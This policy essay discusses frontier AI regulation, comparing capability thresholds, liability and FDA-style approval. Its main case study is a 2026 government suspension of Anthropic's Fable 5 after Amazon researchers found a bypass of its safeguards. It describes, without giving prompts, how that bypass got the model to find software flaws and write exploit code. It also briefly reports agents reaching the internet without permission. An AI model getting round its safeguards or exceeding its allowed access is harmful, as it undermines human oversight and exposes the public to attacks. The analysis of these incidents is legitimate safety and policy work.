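Another way to reduce developers' discretion is to set the same capability threshold for all of them. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to work out where to set it. For deliberate misuse, they calculate the expected harm of each kind of attack by multiplying attempts, success rate and damage, as in the earlier biological example. They add up the extra harm due to AI and adjust it for how freely people can use the model. For cyberattacks, they start with an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year (90% range: $100 billion to $1 trillion). They divide this among ten kinds of attack and estimate how many more of each a model as capable as Mythos Preview would make possible.

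For example, the estimate assumes 50,000 attempts a year to take over a large company's network, each doing $4 million of damage if it succeeds. It also assumes that AI adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of those succeed, so the added damage is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. The estimated total for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion a year if the model is available to the public.

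The comparison uses a reference level of $1 billion, taken from California's definition of catastrophic risk. To stay below that level, a developer would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5% of what public access would allow.

| Who can use the model | Estimated extra harm per year |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
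| Trusted access | $0.32 billion |

Anterola and colleagues warn that the figures are illustrative. They guessed the effects of filters and trusted access, and they left out the help that AI gives defenders. If that help cancelled out all the extra low-skill attacks, about $18 billion of harm would remain. California's $1 billion figure is also a poor comparison, because it applies to a single incident, while their figure is a yearly total made up mostly of small frauds and thefts.

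Their estimate may be too low in one respect, because it counts only additional attacks and leaves out any help to criminals who were already active. In the network example, half of the existing attempts succeed without AI. If AI raised the success rate of those attempts to 60% as well, that would add another $20 billion to the estimate, more than the extra attempts do.

A bigger problem is that the dollar estimate hardly distinguishes a very capable model from a weaker one. Anterola and colleagues still get $49.9 billion for a model that can't complete a full network attack. By that measure, developers should have restricted public access long before Mythos Preview.

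The proposed cyber threshold applies when a model first completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network within a fixed computing budget. GPT-5.5 did this in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six, so a shared threshold of this kind would have covered both. OpenAI designated GPT-5.5 as "High". Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold for Mythos Preview, although it chose not to release the model to the public.

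The test is easy to check but sensitive to luck. Anterola and colleagues want the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success is always enough to meet that condition. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have about a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts and not meeting the threshold. With 50 attempts, that chance falls to about 8%.

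The paper could not set a biological threshold. Serious attacks are so rare that there is almost no data for estimating success rates, and no single test covers the whole process, still challenges the best models and has outside validation. The paper suggests that a future threshold might be based on expert estimates of how much AI helps with the hardest practical steps.

The proposed limit for AI research is five times the normal rate of progress for at least three months. This is roughly equivalent to Anthropic's standard of double the normal rate for a year, since both amount to an extra year of progress. Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times the normal rate. The limit is deliberately the least demanding one that fits the companies' existing policies, so it would make cheating harder without requiring them to be much more cautious.

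No regulator can enforce any of these thresholds yet. As Anterola and colleagues observe, California penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks but not for falling short of a common standard.

### When regulation works better than liability

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell argued that liability works well when companies know more about the risks than officials do, because it lets the companies choose the precautions. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue. He added that liability tends to have lower administrative costs, because courts are needed only after harm occurs.

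The answer differs for the two kinds of harm that recur in debates about dangerous models.

| Question | A break-in at one company | A widespread biological attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who knows the risk? | Mostly the developer, which has the model and its records | The developer knows the model, but governments may know more about weapons and attackers |
| Could the developer pay? | Usually | Probably not |
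| Would victims sue and win? | Quite possibly, if they can trace the attack | Often not, because they couldn't show that the model made the difference |
| Which approach works better? | Liability | Regulation |

Capability thresholds are mainly meant to prevent harm of the second kind, so the case for regulating them is strong. The administrative cost should also be modest, since only a few companies build the most capable models.

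The two approaches can also work together. A regulator could require a minimum set of tests, which would catch the most careless developers. Liability would give the others a reason to do more, provided that meeting the minimum didn't fully shield them from liability.

### The case against tighter rules

A regulator that knows less than the developers will sometimes make decisions worse. Suppose a missed capability would cost $50 billion for either of two models, but a needless designation would cost $1 billion for the first and $10 billion for the second, which is much more useful in medicine. Society's thresholds for restricting them are 2% and 17%. If the regulator can't tell the models apart and uses the average cost, it will set a single threshold of about 10%. It will then wrongly let through the first model at a 5% chance of danger and wrongly restrict the second at 12%.

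Vague rules create a similar problem. When New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). But detailed rules go out of date quickly in a field where a test can become too easy within a year. Letting a specialist office update the details is a sensible compromise, if the office can hire people who understand the models.

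CGTN (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called unnecessary regulation the biggest threat to American innovation. Some of the regulatory burden falls hardest on newcomers. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published one document explaining how its practices meet California's and the EU's requirements. The company already had a safety policy to adapt and noted that some of its practices go beyond the law, whereas a newcomer would have to create all of this from scratch.

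California eases the problem by placing lighter duties on developers with less than $500 million in revenue. But a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's, and a small company is less able to pay for any harm its model causes. Governments could instead offer small developers free testing, which would lower their costs without exempting their models.

Developers might also move their work to places with weaker rules. This is a serious objection to laws that depend on where a company trains its models, but less so to the EU AI Act. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act covers a model once the developer places it on the European market, so moving the laboratory wouldn't help. The developer could instead keep its best model out of Europe. Europeans would then lose the model's benefits but still face some of the danger, because an attacker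 elsewhere could use it against them.

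## Visible errors, invisible errors and blame

If a developer keeps its best model out of Europe, few Europeans will ever know what they missed. Victims of an attack would know they had been harmed and would want to know who had allowed it. Officials are therefore more likely to be blamed or sued for letting a harmful product onto the market than for keeping a useful one off it. This gives them a personal reason to be stricter than the harm from each kind of error would justify.

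### Blame, cost and omission bias

Blame is what decision-makers suffer when others hold them responsible for an error, such as a hostile hearing or a ruined career. The error's cost is what everyone loses from it, whether or not anyone notices. An official who restricts a model because its expected harm exceeds its benefits is responding to cost, and would make the same decision even if nobody could find out who made it.

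Blame affects the decision threshold in the same way as a developer's own losses. In the flagship example, society's threshold was about 2% and the self-interested developer's was 44%. Suppose an official bears blame equivalent to a tenth of the $50 billion loss from a missed capability, but only a hundredth of the $1 billion loss from a needless restriction. The official's threshold is then 0.01/(0.01 + 5), or 0.2%.

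Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. In a 1990 study, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but could also kill. Many refused the vaccine even when it would kill fewer children than the disease. The choice was imaginary, so they had no reason to fear public anger.

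Fear of blame and omission bias can favour opposite decisions. Both make a drug regulator reluctant to approve a drug, because the regulator has to act to let it onto the market. But US officials have mostly had to act to take an AI model off the market, so omission bias should make them slow to do that even when fear of blame pushes them towards it.

### What drug approval shows

Thalidomide is the usual example of a visible error. Companies sold it to pregnant women in the late 1950s and early 1960s, mostly outside the United States, and it caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 babies. Frances Kelsey, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewer who had held up its approval, became a national hero. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

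The economist Sam Peltzman estimated that rule's effect on consumers in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used the pattern before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the rule. The actual number fell from about 40 a year to about 16, and he found little sign that the missing drugs were mostly useless. He put the net loss to consumers at the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases. New drugs became scarcer in other countries too, so the rule probably wasn't the only cause.

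FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a free-market commentary, describes people who die waiting for a good drug as lying in an "invisible graveyard". The phrase describes the incentive well, but it doesn't show how strongly the FDA responds to it.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has done much of the research on that question. He treats approval as a decision about when to stop waiting. A longer review brings more information, and an approval is embarrassing to reverse, so an agency that values its reputation has reason to wait. But waiting also hurts the agency politically, especially when patients and journalists pay attention. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review by Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), summarises his 2002 study of approvals between 1977 and 2000. Reviews were shorter for diseases with wealthy advocacy groups and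 more media coverage. His main example is AIDS, where activists made the victims of delay as visible as the victims of any bad drug.

The asymmetry can weaken when the people waiting know they are waiting. But the evidence is thinner than many commentators' confidence suggests. Forrest and colleagues found only 15 studies of non-clinical influences on FDA approvals, five of them led by Carpenter. Ten of the studies used approval speed as a main measure instead of the decision itself or its quality.

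### The error rate that would harm patients least

When a trial wrongly finds that a useless drug works, drug researchers call the result a false positive. But its counterpart in AI is a false negative, a missed capability. In both cases, a harmful product reaches the public. The conventional standard allows a drug that doesn't work a 2.5% chance of approval, whatever the disease.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what that rate should be if the aim were to minimise expected harm to patients. The detailed method is in an earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015). They measure harm on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). A bad approval costs each patient 0.07, the average severity of harm from medical treatment in the United States. A wrongful rejection costs each patient the severity of the disease, which they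 calculate as

(deaths + years lived with disability)/(deaths + people living with the disease).

They assume that half of all drugs tested work, and that the ones that don't work have side effects. They then choose the trial size and error rate together, counting the harm to volunteers who take a useless drug and the harm to everyone else from waiting for a good one.

| Disease | US cases in 2010 | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
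| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pancreatic cancer | 23,000 | 0.71 | 27.86% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 78,000 | 0.49 | 16.64% |
| Lung cancer | 290,000 | 0.45 | 14.56% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5.1 million | 0.18 | 5.05% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 8.9 million | 0.12 | 3.25% |
| Diabetes | 23.7 million | 0.05 | 1.32% |
| Prostate cancer | 3.7 million | 0.05 | 1.22% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 9.9 million | 0.04 | 1.12% |

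The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. Someone who will soon die of an untreatable cancer loses little by trying a useless drug and a great deal by missing one that works. Someone with a manageable disease is in nearly the opposite position.

The standard 2.5% is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases in the 2015 calculation. But the five for which it is too lenient, which also include breast cancer and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, account for about three-quarters of the cases. Citing this research as proof that the FDA is too cautious therefore ignores most of the patients.

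The figures for deadly diseases are probably too high as well. The model charges a wrongful rejection with the entire burden of the disease, as if a working drug would have cured everybody. For a trial of a given size, its assumptions imply approving a drug when the trial's test statistic exceeds

s/2 + ln(c₁/c₂)/s,

where s is the average statistic for a drug that works, c₁ is the cost per patient of a bad approval and c₂ is the cost of a wrongful rejection. For pancreatic cancer, s is about 2.8 and the cut-off is about 0.6, which a useless drug would exceed about 28% of the time. If a working drug removed only a tenth of the burden, the cut-off would rise to about 1.4 and the error rate would drop to about 8%. The same change would cut the rate for prostate cancer from 1.2% to about 0.3%. The case for varying the standard by disease survives this change, but the exact percentages don't.

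Blame doesn't explain the 2.5% very well either. A regulator afraid of blame would be too strict for nearly every disease, but the calculation shows a threshold that is too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others, as a fixed convention would be. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the conventional error rates to other industries, particularly manufacturing. The convention still strongly influences trial design. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a statistics blog post, notes that new guidance on more flexible trial designs begins with calibrating them to the usual type of false-positive rate.

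Critics have also accused the FDA of being too lenient. In 2016 it approved eteplirsen, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, although its outside advisers had voted against the drug. The official in charge, who had cited a concern that rejection could threaten the manufacturer's finances, overruled her own scientific reviewers. In 2021 the agency approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease, again against its advisers' recommendation, and a congressional inquiry later found inappropriate collaboration between the agency and the company. Patients hoping for eteplirsen had campaigned hard for it, so the people who would have lost from a rejection were highly visible.

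### What a developer sees

A developer learns about blocked customers within hours, from complaints and lost sales, but a missed capability can go unnoticed for years.

| Result of an error | Who notices | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A harmless request blocked | The user, then the developer | At once |
| A missed capability that nobody exploits | Possibly nobody | Perhaps never |
| A missed capability behind an attack | The victims, and the developer if someone traces the attack | Months or years later |
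| A discovery that a block prevented | Nobody | Never |

In the earlier example of a million biology questions, society was better off with the broad filter, even though it stopped only one more dangerous question than the narrow filter and blocked 900,000 harmless ones instead of 50,000. Now suppose that 1% of blocked users complain and that one in 1,000 dangerous answers is ever reported. Moving to the narrow filter would reduce complaints from 9,000 to 500 and add only 0.001 expected reports of harm. A product team that relied only on complaints and reports would therefore choose the narrow filter.

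This makes it likely that a developer will gradually loosen its restrictions even if its leaders want to be careful. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology filter within two months of the launch complaints. That may well have been the right decision, but there was no similar volume of complaints about dangerous questions that the old filter had let through.

Break-ins can reverse the pattern for a while. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's failure of control was front-page news, and the company paused work it had been willing to resume a few weeks earlier. Neither developers nor officials hear about the drug that a blocked biologist would have found, though developers, unlike officials, do hear from the biologist.

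### The order of 12 June

The clearest test so far of official caution in AI followed Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model.

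In general terms, the report described prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials. Anthropic says the government called it at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade the company.

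The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models or giving any foreign person access to them, anywhere in the world. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not tell which users were foreign, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access to them. Its other models stayed online, so most customers lost no more than the difference between Fable 5 and the next best Claude.

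In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor and already known. It argued that a general standard of recalling models for such findings would stop nearly all new releases by every leading developer.

Later tests supported the company on the main point. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack, even Haiku 4.5, a small and much older Claude. Taking Fable 5 offline therefore did almost nothing to keep those outputs from an attacker. The tests covered only what was in Amazon's report, so they don't rule out that someone could have extended the technique to something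 worse.

On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks after it became unavailable. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which caused small, daily inconvenience to programmers who had never heard of Amazon's report.

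### The government's reasons

The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* analysed it, so most of the reasons given for the order come from officials talking to reporters, often anonymously.

The bypass itself was the main one. According to We Got This Covered, an entertainment site relaying other coverage, a senior White House official said that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. Officials told Axios that they didn't regard rival models as national security threats because none reached the level of Mythos. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) went further than Anthropic, reporting that the workaround gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities.

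Officials also objected to the company's response. Trump's adviser David Sacks alleged that Amodei had called the bypass a minor risk and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. Both sides had a strong interest in having their version believed.

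A third concern predated Fable 5. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations that would get access to the earlier Mythos model, and later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before the launch. This helps to explain why the government banned foreign access, even though an American criminal could use the bypass just as well.

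### Caution or fear of blame?

Suspending a model can be justified even if the reported bypass turns out to be minor. Suppose officials saw a 10% chance that the bypass exposed the model's full hacking ability, and that if it did, leaving it open for a week would cause $5 billion of expected damage. A week's suspension would then prevent $500 million of expected damage, more than enough to justify a cost of $200 million. Once tests had cut the chance to 1%, another week's suspension would prevent only $50 million of expected damage and still cost $200 million.

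Given figures like these, the takedown was reasonable until Anthropic's claim about weaker models could be checked, which takes hours or days of running the reported prompts on a few other models. By 16 June, though, talks had reached an impasse. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build. A demand for zero risk is hard to justify by weighing the harm from each kind of error, but it makes sense for someone who will be blamed for the next bypass.

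Some of the officials' own words also suggest concern about blame. One told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the people in the administration who had argued for giving Anthropic a chance now had doubts. A White House official told Politico that "our hands were tied", quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. After Jassy's call, officials had a warning from a named, credible source. If they had ignored it and an attack had followed, reporters would have found out quickly. Before the call, the same officials had known about the launch and, according to a source close to Anthropic, hadn't objected.

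None of this is conclusive. The warning was new evidence as well as a new source of blame, so even an official who cared only about the public interest would have become more worried on 11 June. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the response was well out of line with the report's contents, but officials had to decide within a day and may have had intelligence that she didn't.

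Distrust explains at least as much as blame does. Earlier in the year the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Even without a grudge, officials who distrusted the company would have discounted its assurance that the bypass was minor and been slow to accept its tests. Caution explains the first few days reasonably well. Distrust is the best-documented explanation for the two weeks that followed, and fear of blame probably made each official more reluctant to be the one who let the model back.

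### When restrictions move out of sight

The effects of the June suspension were visible, unlike those in an invisible graveyard. Everyone affected knew about it by the next morning, security experts criticized it in the press, and Anthropic could run tests and publish the results. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, argues that the reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. The publicity probably also contributed to the reversal.

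The next mistake of this kind may be much less visible. As part of the settlement, Anthropic offered the government more access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce. Testing before release is a good idea, since officials can find a problem before customers depend on the model. But if they ask for a three-month delay at that stage, users lose nothing they already have, and the developer has reasons not to complain. One person familiar with the June order told Axios that companies would no longer dare to cross the White House. AI regulation would then look more like drug approval, including the unseen harm from delays that critics of the FDA object to.

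### Publishing both error rates

The simplest remedy is to publish both how often a restriction misses harmful requests and how often it blocks harmless ones. So far, Anthropic has published only one of these figures at a time, whichever addressed the latest complaint. In June it reported that its new classifier stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it didn't say how many extra harmless requests the classifier blocked. In August it gave a figure for harmless requests blocked by its biology filter, but not for harmful requests missed.

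Developers should report the number of errors as well as the error rates, because a low rate can still mean many errors. For example, if ten questions in a million are dangerous, a filter that catches 90% of dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones will stop nine dangerous questions and block about 10,000 harmless ones. Developers could measure the wrongful blocks by having experts review a random sample, and the misses by testing the filter on a secret set of dangerous questions. If publishing the exact miss rate would help attackers, developers could share it with an outside auditor instead.

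Designations are harder, because there are only a few each year and the truth often stays unknown, as it has for Opus 4. A developer could still record its estimated probability of danger before each decision and retest old models as methods improve. If it had given ten models a 10% chance each and four turned out to be dangerous, its estimates were almost certainly too low. With accurate estimates and independent models, four or more would be dangerous only about 1% of the time.

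### Counting what a restriction prevents

Montazerhodjat and Lo count patients who never receive a good drug in the same total as patients harmed by a bad one. Nobody has comparable data on blocked AI research, but developers could collect some. If 200 qualified laboratories apply for 100 places in a trusted access programme, half will have to wait anyway, so the developer could choose by lottery and compare the two groups' work a year later.

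Developers might use the results to argue against every restriction, because a company can cite a cure for cancer as a forgone benefit as easily as a critic can cite a pandemic as a risk. The same outside assessors should therefore estimate both the forgone benefits and the risks, under the same standard of evidence. Even a rough estimate would be better than the present practice of either ignoring the benefits or accepting developers' marketing claims about them.

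### Fixed review dates

Restrictions tend to remain after the reasons for them no longer apply, because no one has to decide to keep them. A review date requires someone to make that decision. If the letter of 12 June had required a fresh decision after seven days, officials would have had to explain in writing why the results from weaker models didn't change their minds. A review date also makes use of omission bias, since continuing a restriction becomes an act for which a named person is responsible.

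Drug approval offers evidence that deadlines speed up decisions. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for meeting target dates. According to Forrest and colleagues, the economist Mary Olson estimated that the fees cut average review times by 34%, beyond the effect of the extra money. But Carpenter attributed most of the speedup to the additional staff the money paid for.

Deadlines can also hurry people into mistakes. In 2008 Carpenter and two co-authors reported that drugs approved just before their deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times, though FDA staff disputed the analysis. Officials should therefore have to give a reasoned decision on a dangerous model by its review date, but the model shouldn't be released automatically if they are late. They would also need a common way to judge new evidence.

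Anthropic has started drafting a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for scoring bypasses of a model's safeguards. It would score each bypass on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find the technique. Amazon's technique was apparently easy to use but added nothing that weaker models couldn't provide, and a bypass like that could look fairly serious if the four scores are simply added up. It would be better to give any bypass that adds no capability a low overall score, however easy it is to use.

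### Reporting near misses

Missed capabilities are invisible mostly because they rarely lead directly to disaster. Near-miss reports would reveal some of them while the harm is still small. In US aviation, pilots and controllers have sent confidential reports of dangerous incidents to NASA since 1976, and the regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

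An AI version could cover a capability that testers found only after release, or agents that got past a barrier but did no damage. In late May, OpenAI staff first saw agents reach the internet without permission. If the company had reported this to other developers then, someone might have asked harder questions about the tests. Such reports would need the same kind of narrow safe harbour as test results.

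The same system could collect cases in which excessive restrictions nearly prevented useful work. When a vetted researcher gets past a filter that blocked the same work a month earlier, the developer can record what the researcher then achieved. If a maintainer finds a critical flaw the day after receiving access, everyone can see roughly what harm another month of waiting would have done. Most prevented discoveries would still go unrecorded, but officials and developers would have a few real cases to weigh against the attacks they fear.
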